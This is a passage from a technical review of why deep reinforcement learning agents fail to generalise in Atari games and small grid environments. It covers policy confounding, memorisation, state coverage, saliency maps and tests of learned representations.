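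From the normal start, the agent easily made progress under each rule, but this shows little because the enemies start far away. So Tosch and colleagues placed the enemies close to the player. The agent still did surprisingly well, but they noticed that it was using up its jumps at the beginning to get past the enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly under all three new rules. It survived longer under the old timetable, where the moved enemies return to their scheduled places and the agent never really faces them up close.

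Tosch and colleagues conclude that their agents may have memorised enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. The test without jumps is the closest to the 2018 study, whose agents had only movement actions. It suggests that brittleness in Amidar is not limited to Q-networks, although these detailed results come from a single agent.

Littman describes experiments with a colleague, Zhang, that tested Q-networks on another game, CoinRun. DQN failed to generalise on the full game. When they used only levels of medium difficulty and tested on 10,000 levels, it generalised, but less well than PPO. PPO had an advantage in this comparison because it trained for 50 million steps and DQN for 20 million. With enough training levels, DQN's prediction errors were the same in testing as in training. A Q-network can therefore cope with new levels if its training was varied enough. The Amidar agents'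 training was not, because they always started from the same position.

Newer agents remain brittle in Amidar, but in different ways from one another. The HackAtari tests by Blüml and colleagues included two variants of the game, one with a paint roller as the player and one with pigs as the enemies. Their agents trained for 200 million frames, or 50 million actions at four frames each, which is about as many actions as the 2018 baseline.

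| Algorithm | Original game | Paint roller as player | Pigs as enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 867 | 71 | 480 |
| Munchausen DQN | 1,481 | 160 | 708 |
| i-DQN | 666 | 529 | 70 |
| PPO | 1,052 | 271 | 1,313 |
| IMPALA | 1,215 | 205 | 1,122 |

Judging by their names, the variants change only how the characters look. The results are consistent with this, at least for the paint roller. A PPO agent that received only a mask marking the objects' positions scored 525 in the original and 535 with the paint roller. Human players also scored higher in that variant than in the original.

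Most of the pixel-based agents lost at least three-quarters of their score when the player looked different, but i-DQN lost only about a fifth. When the enemies were pigs, i-DQN lost about nine-tenths of its score, while PPO scored higher than in the original game. Although i-DQN and DQN are both Q-networks, one's failure on a particular edit is a poor guide to how the other will do on it. These variants don't repeat the 2018 edits, because a new appearance doesn't alter the gorilla's starting position or the coloured segments.

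## Finding the cause of a failure

A failed test shows that an agent plays badly from a state, but not why. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. First, the agent may rely on a cue that works only on its usual route. Second, the learning rule may push a Q-network towards memorising. Third, training may have covered too few states or taught the network wrong values for them. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, more varied experience can expose a misleading cue, but a developer may have to change the learning rule if that is at fault.

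### A cue that works only on the usual route

Suau and colleagues study *policy confounding*, a correlation between observations and rewards that holds only because the agent keeps following the same policy. Their main example is a small maze called Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start, so remembering the colour seems necessary.

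Once the agent has learned the shortest routes, it no longer needs to remember the signal. It takes the upper lane after a green signal and the lower lane after a purple one, so its location shows which signal it saw. To test whether the agent relies on its location instead of the signal, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one lane to the other. An agent that goes by location alone then walks to the wrong goal.

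| Signal | Lane | Correct goal | Goal chosen by location | Occurs on the usual routes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Upper | Green | Green | Yes |
| Purple | Lower | Purple | Purple | Yes |
| Green | Lower | Green | Purple | No |
| Purple | Upper | Purple | Green | No |

The last two rows are off-policy states.

Suau and colleagues define the problem using a *state representation*, $\Phi(s)$, which keeps only some of the state's variables. A representation is *Markov* if it is enough to predict the next reward and the next representation, whatever the agent does. It is *π-Markov* if it is enough to predict them for the states and actions that occur under policy $\pi$. In the maze, the signal and the location together are Markov. After the first step, the location alone is π-Markov for an agent that follows the best routes.

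A policy confounds a representation if it changes what the representation predicts, for example about the reward:

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

The left-hand side describes what happens when the agent reaches a state by following its own policy. The "do" on the right-hand side means that someone sets the variables directly, so it includes every state that matches them. An agent that walks to the green goal by itself always earns 1, but one placed there may earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal.

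A π-Markov representation provably never needs more variables than the smallest Markov representation, and sometimes needs fewer. Whenever it keeps fewer, the policy has confounded it. An agent can therefore drop a variable that matters without losing any reward in training. The smallest π-Markov representation may also include variables irrelevant to the task. A table of values avoids the confounding because it keeps every variable.

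### Why DQN passed the maze test

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents with ten seeds each. PPO's return on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on its routes, while its return in the ordinary maze stayed high. DQN did well in both, but only under some settings:

| Agent | On the ice, after settling on its routes |
|---|---|
| PPO | Gets worse |
| PPO, with 20% of actions replaced by random ones | Stays good |
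| DQN, buffer of 100,000 transitions | Stays good |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 transitions | Gets worse |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000, exploring 10% of the time to the end | Stays good |

DQN succeeded with the larger buffer because that buffer retained data from early exploration. In the basic set-up, DQN went from fully random actions to no exploration over the first 20,000 steps. The larger buffer could hold all of those steps and 80,000 later ones, so the network kept training on episodes in which the lane and the signal disagreed. The smaller buffer soon contained only the usual routes. The larger buffer would also lose the early data if training went on long enough.

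PPO and DQN differed in the same way in two other grids. In *Diversion*, a barrier forces the agent from its usual row onto another. The agent can see everything it needs in this grid, so policy confounding can occur without a hidden signal. In *Key2Door*, the agent picks up a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other, and the test starts it near the door without the key. Random actions were not enough to prevent the failure in this grid, probably because a few random moves in a corridor will rarely take the agent to the door without the key, whereas one random move can put it in the wrong lane of the maze.

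Q-networks may still be vulnerable to policy confounding, despite the maze results. Random play soon covers a small maze but not a game of Amidar, and with the settings of Mnih and colleagues, the experience it produces drops out of the buffer early in training. Those settings also include a steady 10 per cent of random actions. That was enough in the maze, but in Amidar an occasional random action changes the board only near the agent's route, so even a large buffer may hold little variety.

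Policy confounding may still explain some of the failures in Amidar. On a fixed route, the coloured segments, the enemies' positions and the displayed score all show how far the game has progressed, so a network could use any of them to decide where to turn next. This fits with what Atrey and colleagues found: their A2C agent played worse when they changed only the displayed score. The 2018 tests don't show which cues the Q-networks relied on. Suau and colleagues point to earlier evidence from larger environments, including the fixed postures of Lan and colleagues' robots, but leave open how common policy confounding is in realistic settings.

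### Testing for policy confounding

This test needs a suspected cue and the variable it may be replacing. In the maze, the cue is the lane and the variable is the signal. The evaluator creates all four combinations and checks whether the agent's choice follows the lane or the signal. An agent with a memory should begin from the normal start and change lanes on the way, as it does on the ice. Any agent placed in the middle of the maze would have to guess, because it would not have seen the signal.

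A second check is to test saved copies of the agent from different stages of training. If scores off the usual route rise and then fall while the training score holds steady, the agent has probably lost an ability it once had. This pattern is consistent with policy confounding, but other kinds of overfitting could also produce it.

Follow-up work looks at which learning rules are most at risk. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studies methods that adjust the policy directly and compares updates based on action values with updates based on the *advantage*, which is the action value minus the average value of all the states that the representation treats as the same. The advantage can be written as

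$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\big)$$

where $P$ is the share of visits that the pair $(s,a)$ accounts for within its group, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the other pairs in the group.

Suppose a Key2Door agent ignores the key and always moves right at a certain location. It has the key on 99 of every 100 visits, and moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. If updates are weighted by action values, a visit without the key has a weight of 0, so the agent learns nothing from it. If they are weighted by advantages, a visit with the key has a weight of 0.01 and a visit without it has a weight of −0.99, which strongly discourages moving right without the key.

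In three simple environments, agents that learned from action values failed off their usual routes, while those that learned from advantages coped. But PPO normally uses advantages too, and it failed in the earlier maze experiments. Suau finds that batch size and the way the software rescales advantages can strongly affect the result, which may explain the difference. The result from the simple environments doesn't apply to the Amidar baseline either, because training adjusts the "advantage" output of its dueling network only through the combined action value.

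### Early targets that favour memorisation

In *temporal-difference learning*, a Q-network learns from targets that include its own estimates. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that, early in training, these targets push a network towards memorising states separately.

Their argument begins with a table of values for a fixed policy. The errors in the table are a mixture of patterns. In a smooth pattern, a state and the states that follow it have similar errors, while in a jagged one the error changes sign from one step to the next. Each pattern has a number $\lambda_i$, which is 1 if the error is the same in every state and −1 if it flips at every step. After training for time $t$, the remaining error is

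$$e_i(t) = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}\, e_i(0)$$

With a discount of 0.99, an error that is the same in every state shrinks at a rate of 0.01, and one that changes sign at every step shrinks at a rate of 1.99, about 200 times as fast. *Monte Carlo* learning uses the returns the agent collected as targets, so all error patterns shrink equally fast.

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between states A and B and earns 1 whenever it leaves A. The true values are about 50.25 for A and 49.75 for B. If both tabular estimates start at 0, then after 20 updates at a learning rate of 0.1 they are about 1.24 and 0.74. The difference between them is already nearly correct, but their average is only 2 per cent of the true average. As a result, A's estimated value is 67 per cent higher than B's, although its true value is only 1 per cent higher.

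A network that trains on such targets has to give very different values to neighbouring states, so it learns to represent them differently. By the time the targets become smoother, its features have already formed. This separation between states weakens generalisation, although Lyle and colleagues note that it can also make training more stable, because an error in one state spreads less to others.

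To measure the effect, they update the network on one transition at a time and record how its estimates change in every state:

$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights after an update on transition $i$. In a table, each update changes one entry, so 100 different states give a matrix of rank 100. If a network had a single weight, every update would change the outputs for all states in the same proportions, and the rank would be 1. A high *update rank* therefore means the network behaves like a table.

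In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank started low and rose sharply within about 5 million frames. The rank stayed low where agents received no reward. Lyle and colleagues also tested agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Early in training, a network that learned only values had a higher rank than networks that chose actions. These results support the proposed mechanism, but a high rank shows only that updates stay local, not how well an agent plays in new states.

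### Copying a trained network into a new one

Lyle and colleagues' remedy is *distillation*, which trains a new network to imitate the finished one, so the new network never has to fit the jagged early targets. On four Atari games, the copies chose more consistent actions when the images were noisy or blended two screens. Copies that imitated only the original's actions matched or nearly matched its score in three of the four games.

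On Procgen, PPO agents trained on ten levels per game were distilled into copies. The copies' generalisation gaps were no larger than the originals', and the copies scored clearly better on new levels in five games. The evidence for Q-networks is weaker because the Atari tests used distorted images rather than new game states. Distillation also replaces moving targets with fixed ones, so avoiding the early targets may not be the only cause of the gain.

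An evaluator who has the network and a record of its play can run the same test. They train a new network on the recorded states, then start both networks from the same off-policy and edited states. The record contains no new experience, so if the new network does better, better coverage cannot be the reason. Distillation is unlikely to remove policy confounding if the record contains only the usual routes, because the misleading cue works just as well on those routes.

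### Evidence against blaming the targets

If bootstrapped targets were the main obstacle, agents that learn from complete returns should generalise better. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) tests this on a grid where an agent carries boxes to target positions. In one version, the agent trains only on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid, and is tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. It can solve the test by combining two moves it has practised separately.

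Temporal-difference methods did slightly better than Monte Carlo methods, but network size made a much bigger difference, with larger networks helping both. This is evidence against bootstrapping as the main cause of poor generalisation, although the test mostly combines familiar positions with new goals and provides less evidence about unfamiliar screens. Both methods became less reliable as the number of boxes grew. Temporal-difference agents could fail when they left some boxes behind, creating an arrangement that was absent from training.

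The benefit of larger networks in the 2025 study also contrasts with the Amidar study, where smaller networks did somewhat better. The 2025 result is stronger evidence about network size because the Amidar result comes from single agents, but the two studies used different kinds of task.

Rising errors on held-out transitions may have a cause other than memorisation. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) finds them in small networks trained on large batches, and attributes them to limited capacity and poor targets that keep changing. It proposes using a larger network or smaller batches.

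A network can also generalise too much. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how a reward for an action raises the value estimate for the same action in similar states. If one of those states comes next, its raised estimate enters the target and pushes the first estimate up again. If the two states share the same estimate, the limit of this inflation is $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99.

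Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, found signs of a similar loop on a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the end. A simple form of prioritised replay sampled the rewarding transition very often, and the network's value errors rose sharply early in training. They think the network probably overestimated the values of nearby states, which then produced large errors and were replayed more often. Updating the older copy of the network less often reduced the rise in errors.

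The Amidar baseline also used prioritised replay and overestimated the values of unfamiliar boards, but it used the standard version, which did not show this rise on the chain. Prioritised replay is therefore at most a possible contributor. An evaluator can test for excessive generalisation by making many small edits to one board and plotting the network's value estimates. If the estimates stay high even where the agent immediately fails, the network is probably generalising from boards that only look similar. If the estimates change sharply after edits that hardly matter, memorisation is more likely.

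### More states or more accurate values

The third explanation is that the agent has trained on too little of the environment. Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate how this can affect unreachable states. Their agent has to reach the centre of a cross, and in each of four training levels it starts on a different arm with a different background colour. On the best routes, the colour alone is enough to choose the right move. A PPO agent solved all four levels but did not reliably solve them with a white background. When the agent also trained from the other arms in each level, the colour no longer predicted the right move, and the agent performed much better with a white background.

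No action changes the background, so the white levels are unreachable. The extra training states were all reachable, but they made the network less likely to rely on colour. Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to *data augmentation*, in which a developer adds altered copies of training images so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant details.

Extra states can also introduce errors. In Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random transitions to DQN's replay buffer and trained 20 seeds. The training score barely changed and the score in new layouts rose slightly, but the network's value estimates became less accurate. They measured accuracy against the best possible values in all reachable states, whereas VEE compares the estimates with the returns the agent went on to achieve.

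The error comes from bootstrapping. A random move may lead to a state where the agent has never taken the action that the network now rates highest. The target then includes an untested value estimate, and the network learns from it as if it were correct. If the estimate is wrong, the network may learn new misleading correlations by fitting it, even as it unlearns the old ones.

Their method, Explore-Go, tries to add states without adding wrong values:

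1. At the start of each training episode, choose a number of steps at random, up to a fixed maximum. In Four Rooms, the maximum was 50 and episodes lasted at most 100 steps.
2. Explore for that many steps and ignore the task's rewards.
3. Treat the state reached as a new starting state, and let the agent play from there.
4. Train the agent only on what happens after the exploration phase.

The agent then follows its own policy from the new start, so it learns what its preferred actions lead to. The method resembles the random opening moves that helped in Amidar and, like training from old states, has the agent practise from varied starts.

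Explore-Go improved the test scores of DQN and PPO agents that trained on 200 Four Rooms levels and were tested on 200 other, unreachable levels. Exploration steps counted towards the total, so these agents learned from less data than ordinary ones. When Weltevrede and colleagues also put the exploration steps into DQN's replay buffer, its value errors grew and its test score fell. This is the best evidence that accuracy matters as well as coverage, although they acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

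Explore-Go had mixed results in larger environments. In a maze built with the game Doom, agents trained on four goal positions and were tested on 14. Explore-Go clearly improved the test score and left the training score about the same. On two simulated control tasks, it had little or no clear benefit when agents received exact measurements, and it clearly helped on only one of the two when they received images. Most of these tasks involve reaching a particular place or position, so it is less certain that the method would help in a game like Amidar.

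### Exploring throughout training

Jiang and colleagues keep the agent exploring until training ends. Several copies of the agent collect experience, some exploring much more than others. The full method, EDE, also trains several value estimators and sends the agent to places where the estimators disagree because the agent lacks experience there. It tries to ignore disagreement that only reflects randomness in the game, which more data would not remove.

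On Procgen, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the strongest earlier method based on action values, with five seeds per game. On Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, EDE scored 11.7 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for Rainbow, which differed only in how it explored. Crafter has no separate set of test worlds, so EDE's higher score there partly reflects faster learning.

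Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with one part of EDE, using different amounts of exploration throughout training. That approach covered more of Four Rooms than Explore-Go but had larger value errors and did worse on new layouts. Simply exploring more had a similar result. Coverage alone therefore does not determine how well an agent generalises. The comparison does not establish that Explore-Go is better than the full EDE method.

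The effect of coverage depends on how long the varied data remain in use. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, DQN explored less and less over 500,000 steps, then trained for another 500,000. Its test scores began to fall after exploration ended, but kept improving when training sampled every state and action in the buffer equally often, regardless of how common each was. This is further evidence that narrow experience late in training can harm a Q-network.

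The same work tested which part of the network produced the improvement. It kept the image-processing layers and the next layer fixed, replaced the rest with a new output layer, and trained that layer on the agent's usual routes. The retrained network regained most of the advantage from varied experience, which suggests that the earlier layers had learned more useful features.

To test this explanation, an evaluator has to train three groups of new agents for the same number of steps, each with several seeds. One group trains normally, another with added random transitions, and a third with Explore-Go. If both changes help equally, wider coverage is probably enough. If Explore-Go helps more and also produces smaller value errors, the accuracy of the value estimates probably matters too. In a game like Amidar, the evaluator would have to measure this accuracy with VEE.

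### Which explanations can hold together

The explanations make different predictions about where an agent will fail and what will help.

| Explanation | Off-policy states | Unreachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Policy confounding | The agent fails where the cue and the real cause disagree | It fails if the edit separates the cue from the cause |
| Memorisation from early targets | It may cope with states it has seen, but not with similar new ones | Failures are more widespread because every starting state is new |
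| Too little coverage | Training on more of these states helps directly | Training on other states helps only if the network learns better features |
| Inaccurate values | Extra experience helps less than it should | Wrong targets can cancel some of the benefit of better features |

Policy confounding and poor coverage often occur together, because an agent keeps relying on a misleading cue only while it sees too few exceptions to it. Weltevrede and colleagues call the two ideas complementary. An agent can also need both wider coverage of states and more accurate values for them.

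Policy confounding usually makes a network ignore a difference that matters, such as the colour of the signal, while memorisation makes it react to a difference that doesn't. The same agent can do both, but with different variables. The distinction is not perfect, because a confounded network may also use an irrelevant variable as a cue. The agent's failure in Amidar looks more like memorisation, since filling one distant segment should matter little, but the network may have been using the coloured segments to tell how far the game had progressed.

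Lyle and colleagues' account implies that bootstrapping in temporal-difference learning weakens generalisation, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues found a small advantage for it. Both could be right if the harm occurs mainly when rewards are frequent and images are unfamiliar. Comparing temporal-difference and Monte Carlo agents on edited Atari games would test this more directly.

Coverage has the strongest evidence at larger scale, with results from Procgen and Doom. Lyle and colleagues also used Atari and Procgen, but their distillation tests don't isolate the effect of the early targets. Direct tests of policy confounding, including the 2025 follow-up, still use small grids.

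An evaluator should start by varying the suspected cue and its cause separately, which requires only the agent and an editable simulator. Distillation also requires access to the network's outputs and a record of its play. Retraining with different experience requires the most resources, but it is the only one of these tests that can show whether better coverage would have prevented the failure.

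## Judging claims that an agent has learned a generalised representation

Witty and colleagues tested how their agents play, and the failures in Amidar led them to question how far Q-networks learn generalised representations. A *representation* is the pattern of activity that a network's layers produce from the screen. It is generalised if it still correctly encodes the parts of the game, such as the gorilla's position or the colour of each segment, when they appear in new combinations.

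### From a failed test to a missing representation

The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that represents the parts of the game would play well after a small, meaningful change to one of them.
2. This agent plays badly after such a change.
3. Therefore, it does not represent those parts.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the Amidar scores support the second premise, especially for filled segments and moved players. The first premise is more doubtful. When Witty and colleagues introduce their example with one filled segment, they expect good play from an agent that has both appropriate representations and a generalised policy. Let $R$ mean that the network represents the parts of the game, $U$ that its later layers use this representation correctly, and $P$ that the agent plays well. Then

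$$(R \land U) \Rightarrow P, \quad \text{so} \quad \neg P \Rightarrow (\neg R \lor \neg U)$$

A failed test shows that the generalised representation is missing, that the later layers misuse it, or both. Witty and colleagues conclude that claims of representation learning need more experiments and analysis, and a failed test justifies that conclusion in any of these cases.

The fault can lie entirely in the layers that choose actions. Suppose the last hidden layer of an Amidar network correctly encodes the direction $d$ of the nearest uncoloured track (+1 for right, −1 for left) and the number $k$ of coloured segments. On its usual route, the agent first goes right and then left. Two rules for the value of "right" minus the value of "left" fit this experience equally well:

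| Board | $d$ | $k$ | Rule A: $d$ | Rule B: $1-2k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start | +1 | 0 | +1 (right) | +1 (right) |
| After the first segment | −1 | 1 | −1 (left) | −1 (left) |
| Usual start, with a distant segment filled | +1 | 1 | +1 (right) | −1 (left) |

Under rule B, the agent goes the wrong way on the edited board, or stands still if it cannot move left there. The hidden layer still encodes both facts correctly, so the policy confounding is only in the output layer.

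In one real network, trained on the puzzle game Sokoban, the final layers limit what the earlier ones can do. In Sokoban, the player must push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied an agent trained on 10-by-10 levels with four boxes. The core of its network can process a grid of any size, but the final layers accept only one size. The researchers replaced the final layers with simple readouts of the core's activity, fitted on levels of the usual size. Without training on larger levels, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. The biggest had three to four times the usual area and number of boxes.

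The modified network still failed on most of the larger levels. The original network's architecture also prevented it from taking a larger grid as input, whereas the Amidar agents received screens of the normal size. Even so, the result shows that an agent's earlier layers can learn more than is apparent from its behaviour.

A failure also counts against a representation only if the representation was supposed to cover the change. Filling a segment is a fair test in this respect, because the Amidar network saw coloured segments throughout training. Adding an 89th segment is less clearly fair, since a network could represent the state of all 88 original segments and have no way to encode another. A network could also track the familiar gorilla perfectly but fail to track a paint roller that replaces it. Whoever makes the claim should state before the test which variables the network represents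 and over what range.

### When good play is not enough

It is also risky to infer a good representation from good play, because a shortcut may still work after the change. The Breakout agents that Tosch and colleagues tested could return the ball from most launch angles, including some they may never have met in training. An agent can do this by keeping the paddle under the ball, so the result is weak evidence about whether the network represents the bricks. After some vertical launches, the agent bounced the ball straight up and down on the centre of the paddle and made no progress.

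An agent that succeeds at many different tasks is less likely to be relying on shortcuts. *General agents contain world models* (2025) formalises this idea for agents that receive a goal as part of their input, such as steering the environment into a particular state. It proves that if such an agent performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, it must have learned an accurate model of how the environment works. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the environment.

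The theorem doesn't apply to the Amidar agents, which had only one goal. It also concerns information that someone could extract from an agent's choices, so it doesn't establish that any layer encodes the gorilla separately from the enemies. But it does support treating near-optimal performance on many different goals in the same environment as strong evidence that an agent has a predictive model, even though a high score on one task is poor evidence.

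### What the activity inside the Amidar networks shows

Witty and colleagues used the activity of the network's last layer to measure how far the edited states lay from the training states. The distances were greatest for states with moved players or filled segments, where the agent also played worst. They conclude that the network does not "recognize" these states and that its representation is inconsistent with those parts of the latent state.

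The measurement is useful evidence against one explanation that Witty and colleagues mention for the failures, which is that the agent's network confuses an edited board with a familiar one. If it did, the two boards would produce similar activity and the distance would be small, which is not what they found.

But a large distance isn't a fault in itself. If the gorilla starts on the other side of the maze, a network that encodes its position correctly has to produce different activity. What matters is how the output layer responds to the difference. In an ordinary Q-network, each output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activity, $\phi$. If an edit changes this activity by $\Delta\phi$, the network's preference for action $a$ over action $b$ changes by

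$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot\Delta\phi$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights for the two actions. A large change in activity may have no effect on the choice, and a small one may reverse it. In the example with $d$ and $k$, the edited board is at a distance of 1 from the nearest familiar board whichever rule the output layer uses, but only rule B makes the agent fail. The distances in the Amidar study would be more informative next to those for boards that are equally unfamiliar but that the agent handles well.

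Witty and colleagues also tested transfer by freezing the convolutional layers and retraining the rest of the network for 25 million steps on their version of Amidar with a different movement rule for the enemies. If the frozen layers had learned useful features, the agent should have been able to use them to learn the new game. Agents trained with more random opening moves generalised better than the baseline in the original game, but they did not consistently earn more reward after retraining. Witty and colleagues contrast this with computer vision, where networks that generalise better usually also have features that transfer better.

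This result suggests that random openings did not help by making the convolutional features more generally useful. The benefit may lie in the later layers, which the test replaced. All the agents may also have had adequate convolutional features, since early layers mostly detect local shapes and the two versions of Amidar look alike. With 25 million steps of retraining, the new layers may also have made up for differences in the frozen ones. The test therefore cannot show that the original features were poor. A control with frozen convolutional layers that had never been trained would show how much the retrained layers can achieve by themselves.

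The result also depends on which layers are frozen. In the study of diverse replay buffers described earlier, retraining the output layer recovered most of the advantage from varied experience, but the researchers froze the layer after the convolutional layers as well as the convolutional layers themselves, and they did not change the rules. The two results are compatible if the more general features form in that middle layer.

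The learning algorithm may also affect what transfers, according to *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026). A transfer result for PPO may therefore not hold for a Q-network. The paper's Atari experiments trained PPO, DQN and QR-DQN agents on one game for 10 million steps, then gave each network a new output layer and trained it on another game. They used three seeds and took about 1,600 hours of processor time, which helps to explain why such tests usually involve few agents.

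### Saliency maps

Researchers often support claims about what an agent has learned with a *saliency map*, a heatmap of the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur each small region in turn and measure how much the output changes. Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of these claims were proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments.

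Some of the explanations were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it's hard to think of an observation that would prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A tester can then edit the game's latent state and check whether the saliency map and the behaviour change as they should if the claim is true. Atrey and colleagues did this for three claims.

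In Breakout, the map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which seemed to support the popular idea that agents aim at tunnels. If they do, the highlight should follow the gap when it moves. But the highlight weakened when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Mirroring the whole scene did not produce a mirrored map either, so the highlight depended on where the gap was.

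In saliency maps for an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the gorilla. Edits to the score that lowered the agent's reward barely changed the maps, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or when changing it would lower the reward.

To someone watching the agent play Amidar, enemies seemed more salient when they were near the gorilla, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for them. Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer and farther away and found correlations between distance and saliency of only −0.06 to 0.04, which did not support that impression.

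They conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them, partly because blurring or masking part of the screen can create an image that the game would never draw. The network's response to such an image may not reflect how it works in normal play. A fairer use of these measurements is to track them alongside behaviour. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares where agents direct their attention with how well they play an altered version of Breakout, testing ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps.

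### The Pong agent that follows its opponent

A saliency map can highlight all the right objects and still give a false impression. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this in Pong, where maps for PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a sensible player would watch.

SCoBots exposed the problem because their decision trees show the reason for each action. In one typical state, the agent chose its move by comparing the height of its own paddle with its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

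Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The SCoBots and the pixel-based PPO agents, all trained in the ordinary game, fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents dropped similarly. A SCoBot trained without information about the opponent could play both versions, so the game was still playable when the agent could not see the opponent.

The evidence is slightly less direct for the pixel-based agents, since a screen without an opponent is unfamiliar and might have disrupted the network in some other way. The Lazy Enemy variant helps because all the objects stay visible, and agents do badly there too. A more precise test would put the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights in many otherwise normal positions and record which one the agent's paddle follows.

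An agent that follows the opponent instead of the ball could still pass many plausible tests of whether it represents the ball. If a tester changed the ball's colour, the opponent would still track the ball and the agent could still follow the opponent. Failures also need careful interpretation, because even in the simplified games of Blüml and colleagues, a drop in performance shows only that something in the agent's strategy was fragile. Identifying what was fragile takes a more specific test, such as making the opponent invisible.

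### A system that does extrapolate

Witty and colleagues acknowledge that learning a policy that extrapolates is possible with the right representation, and cite work on Breakout as their example. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, built a system that learns what causes what in a game, instead of learning directly which action to take. Its knowledge consists of *schemas*, small rules that predict one property of an object, or a reward, at the next step. One rule might be that a ball moving down onto the paddle will move up. A schema applies only if all its conditions hold, and any applicable schema is enough to produce the effect:

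$$\text{schema}_k = \mathrm{AND}(\text{conditions}_k) \qquad \text{effect} = \mathrm{OR}(\text{schema}_1, \dots, \text{schema}_n)$$

If no schema predicts that an object will move, the system predicts that the object will stay where it is. To choose its actions, the system searches for a reward that seems reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it. In a new layout, it has to make a new plan but can use the same rules.

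Kansky and colleagues trained the system on a small version of Breakout and tested it on other versions without further training. They compared it with A3C, a method that learns a policy directly. They trained A3C on standard Breakout. The table gives average scores. In the juggling game, the player must keep three balls in the air, and the best possible score is 0.

| Variation | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema network |
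|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The schema network received a list of objects with their positions and types, so it did not have to recognise them from pixels. A3C still did poorly when it received similar information, so this information alone does not explain the difference in performance. However, A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, compared with the 50 million that DQN usually receives, and Kansky and colleagues give no score for it in standard Breakout. We therefore cannot tell how much of its poor performance came from the variations and how much from being bad at standard Breakout.

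Another experiment in the same paper tested directly whether the system had learned the cause of a reward. In training, hitting bricks of six colours earned 1 point and hitting bricks of two colours lost 1 point, and the bricks were arranged randomly. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The schema network and A3C had both trained until they stopped improving. The schema network averaged 5.8 points, A3C with object labels 1.6, and A3C with only the image −3.8, though scores varied widely. This is better evidence than the first comparison because short training is a less likely explanation for A3C's lower scores.

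For one kind of system, these results support the first premise of the argument from failure. An agent that represents objects separately and plans with that knowledge can play well after a meaningful change. The results don't show that a deep network has to represent objects in the same way, or that a network that fails lacks such a representation.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

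A more direct way to study a representation is to train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts some property of the game from the network's activity. If a probe can predict the ball's position, the network contains information about that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a successful probe does not show that the network uses this information. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, and later layers may not use what it detects.

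Learning from reward alone does not guarantee that a network will encode useful information. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes an agent with a memory that was also trained to predict its own position. When the agent was trained without this extra task, a probe could not predict its position better than chance, and the agent performed worse.

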